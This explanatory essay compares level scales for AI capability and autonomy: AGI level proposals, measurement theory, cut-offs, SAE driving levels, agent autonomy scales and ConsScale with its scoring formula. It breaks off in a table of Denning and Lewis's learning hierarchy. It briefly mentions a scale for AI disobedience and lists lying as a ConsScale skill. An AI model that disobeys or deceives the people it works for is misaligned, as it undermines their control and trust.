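# Classifying machine cognition on a zero-to-five scale: what separates the levels, and what arbitrary cut-offs do to comparisons

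## What a level scale is and what its numbers mean

A level scale for machine cognition is a small set of ordered classes, often numbered 0 to 5, into which researchers sort AI systems or the tasks they give them. Research groups, AI companies and an intergovernmental body have published such scales, some modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Someone who rates a system "level 3" claims that it meets the conditions for that level on a particular scale, so readers learn almost nothing from the number unless they know which scale was used.

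Level 3 means something different on each of three scales that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, reserves level 3 ("Expert") for systems that do at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has only three levels, and the third is for a system that can take a vague goal and go on developing itself without human help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) runs from 0 to 4, and its level 3, "Baby AGI", requires, among other things, self-improvement in several domains at or above a rate that the assessors publish in advance. The same system could correctly be rated level 3 on one of these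 scales and level 1 on another.

None of them has become the standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), found no systematic framework that was both comprehensive and understandable to policy makers, and offered its own. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also started from the lack of a clear framework. Like the 2023 levels, their paper came from Google DeepMind, and some of the same people worked on both.

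People want levels because the ordinary evidence about AI is hard to interpret. Most of it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method that researchers use to compare systems. These systems are now mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and program on a wide range of subjects. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on a set of mathematics competition problems. That average doesn't provide an informed estimate of the model's chances on either a very easy problem or a very hard one from the set. A level is meant to describe what a system can do in terms that hold beyond one test.

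"Cognition" on these scales means performance on non-physical tasks, such as reasoning, remembering, using language or learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues use this definition and treat physical skill as desirable but not required. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and consider only what a system accomplishes, not how. A high level therefore doesn't show whether a system has conscious experience. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition, partly because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. The boundary between cognitive and physical skill is less clear than the definition suggests, since Burnell and colleagues count motor control as part of one faculty and the OECD rates robots as well as software.

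Anyone who builds a level scale has to choose what to rate, what should separate one level from the next, where to put the cut-offs, and how to combine results on many abilities. A cut-off is the value or condition at which one level ends and the next begins. Most disagreements between scales come from one of these four choices.

### What the rating is a rating of

A level can be assigned to a task or to a system. Zhou and colleagues rate each test question by how much of an ability it demands, then work out a system's level from the questions it answers correctly. Morris and colleagues rate systems directly by comparing their performance with people's.

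"System" is ambiguous because a language model usually reaches its users inside a harness, the surrounding software that gives it instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the model and harness together, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this has the awkward result of making a model "more intelligent" when somebody builds it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by being given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures, so a test of memory for historical events that allows web search measures searching instead.

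A rating can also describe a system in use. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator, was capable of "Expert" work but might be only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best results. They use a separate set of levels for autonomy, or how far a system acts without human direction. The OECD instead rates the state of the art across the whole field, so a level on its scales need not describe any one product, and a specific system may lack some of what the level includes.

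A level scale can rate either tasks or abilities. An earlier OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that success at one task is poor evidence about anything else. Chess programs reached superhuman strength in the late 1990s, but programs took about twenty more years to match people at Go, and they used completely different methods. An ability should carry over from one task to the next. But nobody can observe an ability directly, so its rating always has to be inferred from performance on tasks, and that inference can be wrong.

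### Descriptions and rankings

A criterion-referenced level is defined by what must be done to reach it, regardless of how many can do it. For example, everyone who can see well enough, knows the signs and can handle a real car in traffic passes a driving test. The psychologist Robert Glaser gave an early definition in 1963. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* quotes him as saying that the standard of comparison is "the behavior which defines each point along the achievement continuum".

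Levels are norm-referenced when they depend on standing within a group, as in a class ranking. A pupil who comes third out of thirty has done better than twenty-seven classmates but may still be unable to solve an equation. *Setting Standards* reports the standard objection, which dates back to 1973, that whether a candidate passes depends partly on how good the other candidates are. Norm-referencing suits an employer who needs the best ten applicants, but it doesn't guarantee that those ten are competent.

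The usual norm-referenced measure is the percentile. In the sense that matters here, it is the percentage of a group that a system outperforms:

percentile = 100 × (people who score below the system) ÷ (people in the group)

If 250 people take a test and a system outscores 225 of them, the system is at the 90th percentile. That percentile depends on both the system and the group it is compared with, called the reference population. If the 250 people were replaced with people who scored higher, the system's percentile would fall even though its answers had not changed.

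The meaning of a level depends a great deal on which people the system is compared with, so a claim of "human level" is incomplete unless it names the population. The scales use different populations. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who are not fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want the population of the whole world, which they estimate from narrower samples. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare systems with average human performance and others with experts.

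Romero and colleagues point out that descriptions also have a weakness, because descriptions for different abilities share no unit. One can grade short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person recalls, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) by a written rubric, but nothing makes level 3 in one equal to level 3 in the other. Percentiles provide a common unit, the share of people outperformed. This is probably the best argument for norm-referencing, and it matters when someone wants a single overall level.

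### Combining abilities, and the arithmetic that levels permit

Suppose a system is at level 4 in reasoning, level 4 in language and level 1 in memory. Its overall level is 3 if we take the average, 1 if we take the minimum, and 4 if we take the level it reaches on most abilities. Each of these is an aggregation rule, and real scales use different ones. Morris and colleagues use the level a system reaches on most tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a strict minimum, under which a system has a level only if its worst result in every family of abilities passes the threshold. Burnell and colleagues publish a profile, which gives a separate result for each of the ten faculties instead of combining them.

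Averaging is the hardest of these rules to justify, though it looks the most natural. The reason comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). A British scientific committee had argued for years over whether human sensation could be measured, without agreeing. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, thought the members were really disagreeing about the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how freely one can change the numerals without losing what they record.

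| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Arithmetic it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Counting cases, finding the commonest class |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
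| Ratio | Equal ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Statements such as "twice as long" |

Each row also permits the arithmetic of the rows above it. Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the test for a statistic, which is whether it still holds when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced by another. For example, 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, because the ratio depends on where each scale puts its zero.

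Most level scales appear to be ordinal. Level 4 is above level 3, but nothing in the definitions makes the step from 3 to 4 as large as the step from 1 to 2. This matters when results are averaged. If system A is at levels 1, 1 and 5 on three abilities and system B is at 2, 2 and 2, A has the higher average, 2.33 against 2. But levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an ordinal scale can be renumbered 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, because the order stays the same. A's results become 1, 1 and 7, with an average of 3, and B's become 4, 4 and 4, with an average of 4. B now has the higher average, although neither system's abilities have changed. B has the higher median under both numberings.

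Even the median and the minimum are meaningful only if level 2 in memory is as high as level 2 in reasoning, so that any renaming of the levels applies to both. If each ability has its own unrelated scale, the lowest number in a system's profile may not mark its weakest ability.

Percentiles are legitimate on an ordinal scale, but they do not turn it into an interval scale. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile and moving from the 89th to the 99th are both gains of ten points, but they can reflect very different improvements in performance. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are attempts to approximate interval scales.

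He was also less strict than his reputation suggests. He accepted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and held that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians reject his whole approach. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his categories ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Their objection is a reason not to ban averaging, but anyone who averages levels still needs some reason to think the steps are roughly equal.

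A zero on a level scale also may not mean that an ability is absent. Level 0 on Morris and colleagues' scale is a category label meaning "No AI", and their example is a calculator, which does arithmetic better than any person. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, 0 means that a task makes no demand on an ability, which is at least the right kind of zero for a ratio scale. Romero and colleagues claim that levels of this type form ratio scales in Stevens's sense, which is a much stronger claim than saying the levels are ordered.

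### Where the cut-offs fall

Educational testers have argued about cut-offs for decades, because an examination needs a pass mark. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, describes an early assumption that a correct pass mark exists and experts need only find it. Most specialists abandoned this assumption. In the commonly used models, competence varies continuously, and the pass mark divides it artificially in two. In 1978 Gene Glass went further and called setting pass marks arbitrary and capricious. His critics replied that a pass mark can rest on judgement without being capricious.

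A method from 1954 shows how a pass mark can be set in explicit steps. For each question on a multiple-choice test, judges decide which wrong answers a barely competent candidate would rule out. If a question has five options and the candidate can reject two, the chance of guessing correctly from the rest is one in three. On fifty such questions, the candidate would be expected to score between 16 and 17, so the pass mark is 17. Other judges might arrive at 15 or 20, and Cizek notes that this method often produces lower pass marks than its rivals. But anyone who disagrees with the 17 can see how it was calculated and dispute a particular step.

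The age of majority is a familiar example of a cut-off that is conventional within a sensible range. Courts and banks need a fixed age at which people can sign contracts, even though nobody becomes competent overnight. There are good reasons not to set it at 8 or 40, but somewhere in the late teens or soon after, one age works about as well as another, provided that everyone knows it. Other cut-offs have no reason behind them, and the people who chose them could not say what would go wrong if the line moved a long way. Both kinds get called "arbitrary", but this is a fair criticism only of the second.

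*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets numeric gates that may be either reasonable conventions or arbitrary cut-offs. Its level 1 requires, among other things, that a system succeed at least 60% of the time with three or more tools when conditions shift mildly. The paper presents such figures as defaults that particular fields may tighten. The 60% figure would be a convention if it were backed by an argument about what people can safely leave to a system that succeeds that often but not to one that succeeds 30% of the time. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, give a sensible range but no figure within it. They expect that a general system must pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them, but they decline to specify the percentage, which leaves each evaluator to choose one.

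Moving a cut-off on a level scale can change which of two systems ranks higher. Cut-offs also discard information, since everything between two neighbouring ones receives the same number. Defenders of level scales sometimes point out that all measurement rests on convention. Romero and colleagues give the example of the metre, which its inventors derived from the distance between the pole and the equator and could have derived from something else. The comparison holds only for units, because a different metre would change every length by the same factor and leave every comparison between lengths intact. A driving test can't avoid losing information, because the examiner has to say yes or no. Michael Kane, whom Cizek quotes, advised testers to settle first whether they needed a passing score at all, and a researcher who only wants to describe an AI system may well not need one.

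## Driving automation: six levels defined by who does what

Several scales for AI borrow their form from a standard for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the standard in January 2014. SAE took most of the scheme from five levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The SAE committee added many definitions and a sixth level at the top.

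A J3016 level applies to a feature, such as automated parking, not a whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The level also covers only the "dynamic driving task": steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. This task excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

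### The questions that separate the levels

A feature's level depends on whether it steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds to events, whether it copes when something fails, and whether it works only in set conditions, as the following table shows.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Conditions |
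|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

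A system raises a car above Level 0 only if it does its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0 because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic.

For the person in the driver's seat, the biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system can miss some events, so the driver has to supervise it the whole time. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must take over when the system signals, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can be asleep. If the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, it brings the car to a stable stop by itself, for example by parking on the hard shoulder.

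The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the feature to work. These can include types of road, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A Level 5 system has no such limits, although it only has to drive where a "typically skilled human driver" reasonably could. This is a loose comparison with people because it doesn't specify a percentile.

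### A higher level does not mean a better driver

Suppose a car can drive itself across a continent, through rain, roadworks and city traffic, and needs a correction from its driver about once every 10,000 miles. It is Level 2 because its manufacturer designed it for a driver who watches the road throughout, and it would remain Level 2 if its engineers halved the number of corrections. A shuttle that carries students around a campus at walking pace, on one fixed route, and parks itself if anything breaks is Level 4 because it needs no supervision, even though almost anyone would call the car the better driver.

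SAE International says its levels "do not specify or imply hierarchy in terms of relative merit", and they don't rank the sophistication of the technology. The standard contains no claim that a higher level is more intelligent. The committee calls the levels nominal, which in Stevens's classification would make them labels, like the numbers on football shirts. It also rules out fractions such as 2.5 and descriptions such as "partial" Level 4.

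The levels seem to form an ordinal scale rather than a nominal one, since nominal labels, such as shirt numbers, have no order. At each higher level, the system takes over more of the work or does the same work in more conditions, and the committee itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". The scale ranks how much driving people hand over, not how well the system drives.

The shuttle gets its high level partly because the standard combines a system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role into one set of levels. The committee acknowledges that the two are independent and that it merged them for simplicity. Enclosed airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads and bad weather needs considerably more capable technology. An accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature therefore has to include its operational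 design domain as well as its level, because the level alone doesn't show how hard the driving is.

### Why a role boundary is less arbitrary than a score boundary

Suppose a regulator rated cars by the average distance between corrections and set a cut-off at 10,000 miles. A car that averaged 9,900 miles would fail and one that averaged 10,100 would pass, although nobody would have reason to behave differently in the two cars. A cut-off of 9,000 or 12,000 miles would be about as justified.

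The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is different because a person's duties change there. Someone who must watch the road at Level 2 may read a book at Level 3. This change would matter to them even if nobody had numbered the levels. There is also no obvious way to move the boundary slightly, because the person either has to supervise or doesn't. I think this is the strongest argument for defining levels by role, and it explains why the committee can reject fractional levels without seeming pedantic.

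But a definition based on roles may still depend on a hidden number. Under J3016, the manufacturer decides when a system is reliable enough for its user to stop watching. If the manufacturer privately settles on one correction per 10,000 miles, that cut-off is as open to dispute as the regulator's, but harder to challenge because outsiders can't see it.

SAE International says that levels are assigned rather than measured, because no complete set of tests could verify them. A level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. If a Level 5 system meets a road it cannot handle, it does not automatically drop to Level 4. If the user of a Level 3 system falls asleep, they are still responsible for taking over. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. So two cars could behave identically on the road but have different levels if only one manufacturer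 intends its customers to supervise.

That is acceptable for establishing what the person in the car is supposed to do, but it is a serious limitation when comparing how well cars drive. A scale for machine cognition usually has to support something closer to that comparison.

The argument about roles also gives less support to the boundary between Levels 4 and 5, because the user is a passenger at both levels and only the conditions differ. Even Level 5's "unlimited" conditions need some interpretation, since a system that could drive anywhere in the United States but could not legally cross into Canada would still count as Level 5.

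### The ten-level scale of 1978 and its critics

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before self-driving cars. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous undersea robots were not available, so the practical question was how much a computer should help. The report became known for its ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later gave a version of it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In their version, the human does everything at level 1, the computer offers a full set of alternatives to choose from at level 2, and the computer decides and acts without the human at level 10.

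*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had traditionally given each task either to a person or to a machine. A scale with intermediate steps was an improvement. Researchers became interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on when they had to act.

A single ladder gives only one number to a job with several parts. An underwater vehicle might analyse its sonar readings automatically and leave every decision to the operator, while another might leave the analysis to the operator and carry out the resulting orders by itself. Neither is simply "more automated". Sheridan, who had helped to build the single ladder, therefore worked with Parasuraman and Wickens to revise it. They asked which functions to automate and how far to automate each, and treated gathering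 information, analysing it, deciding and acting separately.

A second criticism is that a table of roles can suggest that the driver simply keeps whatever tasks the system has not taken. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can give the operator new things to coordinate. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, reviewed research in which drivers turned to other activities once automation was on, partly from boredom, and lost track of the traffic. This is a problem at Level 2, where the driver's remaining job is to pay attention to the system even though it seldom seems to need it.

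In Pandey's experiment, people played a video game in a simulator while a Level 4 system drove. Those who received vibrations signalling road conditions answered more questions about the traffic correctly, and looked up less often, than those who received none. Both groups had the same level of automation, so knowing the level would not have shown how aware the drivers were.

SAE International wrote J3016 to provide a common vocabulary, partly to help people decide what laws and regulations should cover. Defenders of the levels can therefore reply that it was never a model of human attention. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupants do none of the driving, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving. A law that used the term loosely could cover all three. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported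 that the US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and called J3016 the de facto global standard.

Regulators needed to know who was supposed to be driving, and the levels gave them an answer. But adoption of the levels doesn't show that people understand them. Pandey wrote that drivers might have to take over even at Level 4, depending on the system, whereas J3016 requires a Level 4 system to be able to reach a safe stop without them. The committee evidently knew that the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 caused difficulty. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021) lists clearer language on those levels as chief among that year's revisions, and describes the whole classification as "perpetually controversial".

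### From drivers to the users of AI agents

The same need for a vocabulary led researchers to adapt the levels for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) complained that companies use "data agent" both for simple chatbots that write database queries and for products sold as autonomous "data scientists". They cite J3016 as the inspiration for their six levels, L0 to L5.

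At L0 people do all the work. An L1 agent suggests a query or some code, and a person checks and runs it. An L2 agent can use databases and other tools itself, but within a workflow a person designed. At L3 the agent designs the workflow and a person supervises. At L4 nobody supervises, and the agent looks for problems to work on without being told to. At L5 the agent invents new methods.

The levels up to L4 mostly describe roles, although they don't match the driving roles with the same numbers. A person supervises an L3 data agent, which makes it closer in that respect to a Level 2 car, since the user of a Level 3 car need not supervise it. The human already has no role at L4, so L5 has to be defined by greater ability, and somebody must judge whether a method is new enough to count.

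Luo and colleagues also describe current research systems as "Proto-L3", because they show some L3 abilities but typically work in constrained environments with selected tools and data. J3016 doesn't allow for such a label, because a driving feature that does the whole job in narrow conditions just has a narrow operational design domain. The data-agent scale requires a wide range of tasks for L3, so a narrow system falls short of the level, but the scale sets no fixed boundary for "wide".

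*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes five levels that Feng and colleagues named after what the user does. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs every action, and at level 2 a collaborator who plans and acts alongside the agent. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver whom the agent involves only in specified risky situations, and at level 5 an observer who can only monitor. This scale is closer to the idea behind J3016 than the data-agent scale is, because even its top level gives the user a role.

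Some of these boundaries should still work outside driving. An agent either can or cannot send a payment before a person approves it, and software can enforce that limit. Collaborating with an agent is much harder to distinguish from being consulted by it, since a user might do both within minutes in the same conversation.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, runs into this difficulty with another L0 to L5 scale adapted from vehicles. Her example of L1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing until the user approves. She later notes that such tools now often correct errors without asking, but still describes their autonomy as L1. In her application of the scale to disobedience, a guide dog is at L2 when it refuses to cross a road and at L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. J3016 avoids most of this difficulty because it rates one feature at a time, and a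 car's feature is either engaged or not, whereas a dog or a general-purpose agent changes roles without anyone engaging a feature.

Driving has two further advantages over open-ended work. First, it has a fixed list of subtasks, so "the system does all of it" has a definite meaning. SAE International could leave the choice of destination off that list, but Luo and colleagues add the comparable choice, what to work on, at L4. Second, a car in trouble can usually stop. An agent that stops halfway through changing a company's database may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on, and errors in data work can spread to later stages before anyone notices.

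So we can infer less about an AI agent than about a car from its user's role. Liu and colleagues assess an agent's risk using Feng's levels and twelve other ratings, including whether its actions are reversible, how sensitive its data are and how many systems it can reach. A high rating on any one of them puts the agent in the highest risk tier. An agent at the lowest of the five autonomy levels, where it acts only on its user's command, is therefore still in the top risk tier if it has full authority to carry out financial transactions.

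## ConsScale and a hierarchy of learning machines: levels defined by function and construction

The driving levels classify a machine by how it shares work with people. ConsScale classifies artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them, by their construction, meaning which parts they have and what those parts allow them to do or learn. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, not how it does it, but a full ConsScale rating requires an assessor to examine how the agent is built.

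*ConsScale* (Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel, 2008) has 13 levels, from -1 to 11, modelled on animal evolution and the development of human children.

| Level | Name | What it adds | Analogy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | Disembodied | Nothing; no clear boundary with its surroundings | Amino acid in a protein | 0 |
| 0 | Isolated | A body | Isolated chromosome | 0 |
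| 1 | Decontrolled | Sensors and means of acting, unconnected | Dead bacterium | 0 |
| 2 | Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus | 0.18 |
| 3 | Adaptive | Memory, learning new reflexes | Earthworm | 2.22 |
| 4 | Attentional | Selecting and evaluating what matters | Fish | 12.21 |
| 5 | Executive | Switching between several goals | Four-legged mammal | 41.23 |
| 6 | Emotional | Monitoring its own state | Monkey | 101.08 |
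| 7 | Self-Conscious | A model of itself, using tools | Child of 18 months | 200.03 |
| 8 | Empathic | Models of others, making tools | Chimpanzee | 341.45 |
| 9 | Social | Lying, reporting mental content, culture | Child of four | 524.54 |
| 10 | Human-Like | Advanced language, passing the Turing test | Adult human | 745.74 |
| 11 | Super-Conscious | Several streams of consciousness at once | None | 1000 |

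Each level from 2 upwards requires certain components and cognitive skills. The components start with a body, sensors, a means of acting and something that connects sensing to action. Higher levels add memory, an attention mechanism, a model of the self and models of others. The second version of the scale lists 44 skills, ten of them at level 4 and only one at level 2.

Arrabales (2009) writes, in a paper that applies ConsScale to video games, that an agent reaches a level "if and only if" it meets the conditions of that level and every lower one. A system that lacks one skill required at a level therefore cannot reach that level or any higher one, whatever else it can do.

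### Rating a video-game bot

To rate a working agent, an assessor first defines what it can sense and do in its environment, then inspects its components and tests it for each skill. Arrabales did this for three bots in Unreal Tournament 3, a game in which players score by killing one another. The bots could run, turn, fire, see other bots, detect contact and damage to themselves, and count their ammunition.

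One of them, Attentional-Bot, has the single level 2 skill and both level 3 skills. It also has six of the ten level 4 skills: it selects relevant sensations, actions and memories, judges other bots to be friends or enemies, chooses what to store and escapes from attackers. But it doesn't learn by trial and error, evaluate its own progress, plan its next few moves or keep an internal picture of where objects are, so it is level 3 despite its name.

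The ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS) gives partial credit for those six skills. Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Source Code*, on the scale's website, computes it in three steps:

Lᵢ = (n + 10 − Jᵢ)³ ÷ 1000

CLS = (L₂ ÷ 1)² + (L₃ ÷ 2)² + (L₄ ÷ 3)² + … + (L₁₁ ÷ 10)²

CQS = (e^(CLS⁵ ÷ K) − 1) ÷ 10

Here n is the number of skills the agent has at level i, and Jᵢ is the number the scale lists for that level. If n is 0, Lᵢ is also 0. The cumulative level score, CLS, adds up the results for all levels, and the constant K, 0.97062765, makes the highest possible score 1000.

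For Attentional-Bot, L₂ and L₃ are both 1, and L₄ is 6³ ÷ 1000, or 0.216. Its CLS is 1 + 0.25 + 0.005 = 1.255, which gives a CQS of 2.38. A bot with only the level 2 and 3 skills would score 2.22, and one that also had all ten level 4 skills would score 12.21.

The cube makes the last skills on a level count for much more than the first. At level 4, the first skill adds 0.001 to L₄ and the tenth adds 0.271. Arrabales intends this to represent synergy, since planning is more useful to a bot that already has attention and memory. That is plausible, but he reports no measurements favouring a cube over a square, or the fifth power in the last step over the fourth. The distances between scores depend on his choice of exponents, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the cognitive power of a score of 100.

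The boundary between levels 3 and 4 has also moved. *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (Arrabales, 2016) lists five of the old level 4 skills at level 3. Attentional-Bot has all five, so it would still be level 3. Adaptive-Bot, which was also level 3 in 2009, had only the two original level 3 skills, so it would drop to level 2 without any change to its program.

### The order of the skills

Arrabales Moreno and colleagues chose this order because it follows human evolution, which they called the most advanced known example of building a conscious agent. They argued that in living things, doing generally comes before understanding, as when children speak before they learn any grammar. This evidence is about organisms, and they reported no test of whether machines must acquire the skills in the same sequence. Arrabales later called it an open question whether this roadmap is the best one.

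Parts of ConsScale's ordering should hold for almost any machine. An agent can't learn a new reflex without somewhere to store it, and it can't represent what another agent knows about its knowledge unless it can represent what that agent knows. Other parts of the ordering seem more specific to animals. Nothing obvious stops a machine from learning by imitation (level 8) before it can use tools (level 7), or from doing both without emotions that affect its body (level 6).

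The Conscious Robots website uses ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that picked out keywords and replied from a script, as a worked example of a system that skips levels. The site credits ELIZA with a level 9 skill, accurate reporting of mental content, but rates it level 2, with a score of 0.18, because no suitable combination of lower abilities had produced the content. The low rating is sensible, but it would be simpler to say that ELIZA never had the level 9 skill, since it had no mental content to report.

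Conscious Robots also advises assessors to design tests of higher skills so that, whenever possible, a system needs most or all of the lower skills to pass. This helps to exclude imitators like ELIZA, but it also keeps the tests from producing evidence against the order of the skills. If passing a test of empathy requires attention, the test cannot identify a system that has empathy but lacks attention.

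Arrabales designed the score to reward systems that complete the levels in order, but it doesn't always do so. He compares system A, which does well at levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but falls short at level 4, with system B, which completes levels 2 to 4 and has no higher skills. A is level 3 and B is level 4. If A has every skill on the levels where it does well and none at level 4, the formula gives A 17.3 and B 12.2, so the system at the lower level gets the higher score. He also claims that a reader can deduce a system's level from its score, but A's score falls in the range for level 4 even though A is level 3.

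A gap at the bottom of the scale lowers the score far more. Level 2 contributes 1 to a cumulative sum that cannot exceed 1.55, so a system with every skill on the scale except fixed reflexes would score about 0.005, well below ELIZA.

### Large language models as a test of the order

A language model that only reads and writes is the obvious test case because it learns from text, without first crawling, grasping or looking around. One of the two original level 3 skills is proprioception, sensing the state of one's own body. *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009) adapted this skill to a game, where a bot shows it by looking for health packs when its health is low. An assessor might accept something similar from a language model that keeps track of its remaining computing budget, or might decide that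 a text-only model has no body to sense.

Suppose, very generously, that the model has every other skill up to level 10, including the ability to pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test). Whether it also has proprioception depends on how the assessor interprets the word. If it does, the model is level 10 and scores 746. If it doesn't, the model is level 2 and scores about 40, roughly as much as a complete level 5 agent.

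Tests of language models also give some evidence against a fixed order. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, using tasks ordered by the age at which children master them. Many models came close to human performance on emotional reasoning that children acquire late, but failed the most elementary tests of sensory preference. The paper calls this "developmental inversion" and suggests that the models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. A defender of ConsScale could accept that explanation and deny that the models have the higher skill, as with ELIZA. But the defender would then need to distinguish real skill from simulation without assuming the order.

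Some evidence does support a developmental order. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which models, during training, seem to repeat the order in which a child's brain learns to process language, from low-level features to words and concepts. This supports an order within language, but it doesn't show that attention must come before empathy, or bodily sensation before either.

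*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses developmental order more modestly. It sorts the abilities of language models into layers, partly by when they appear in children and partly by which abilities support others. It treats children's development as supporting evidence for the layers and does not claim that language models pass through the same stages. If a model lacked a lower ability, that would be a reason to reconsider the layers, whereas under ConsScale's rule it would only lower the model's rating.

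### Cognitive skills and consciousness

According to Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the scale covers cognitive skills associated with consciousness and makes no claim about phenomenal consciousness (what it feels like to be something), although names such as "Self-Conscious" suggest that it measures experience. But Arrabales Moreno and colleagues call level 6 the first at which an agent can to some extent be regarded as conscious, and they support the idea that consciousness could emerge from the interaction of specialised processes.

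That idea is a hypothesis about the skills, and a rating doesn't depend on it. If an assessor shows that a bot recognises itself and plans around its own actions, someone who thinks no machine could ever feel anything can still accept the result.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, group theories of consciousness by what each treats as decisive, such as a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure or its organisation as a living body. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories are favoured and how the evidence is read. They warn that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. Two people could therefore agree on which ConsScale skills a system has and still give probabilities at opposite ends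 of the range.

### A hierarchy based on what machines can learn

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis propose a different structural scale in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). They separate levels by learning power, so a machine at a lower level cannot learn functions that a machine at a higher level can. A function here is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as a name for each photograph of a face.

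| Level | Type of machine | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Feedback keeps a process stable | Thermostat |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Programmers supply logical rules | Deep Blue at chess |
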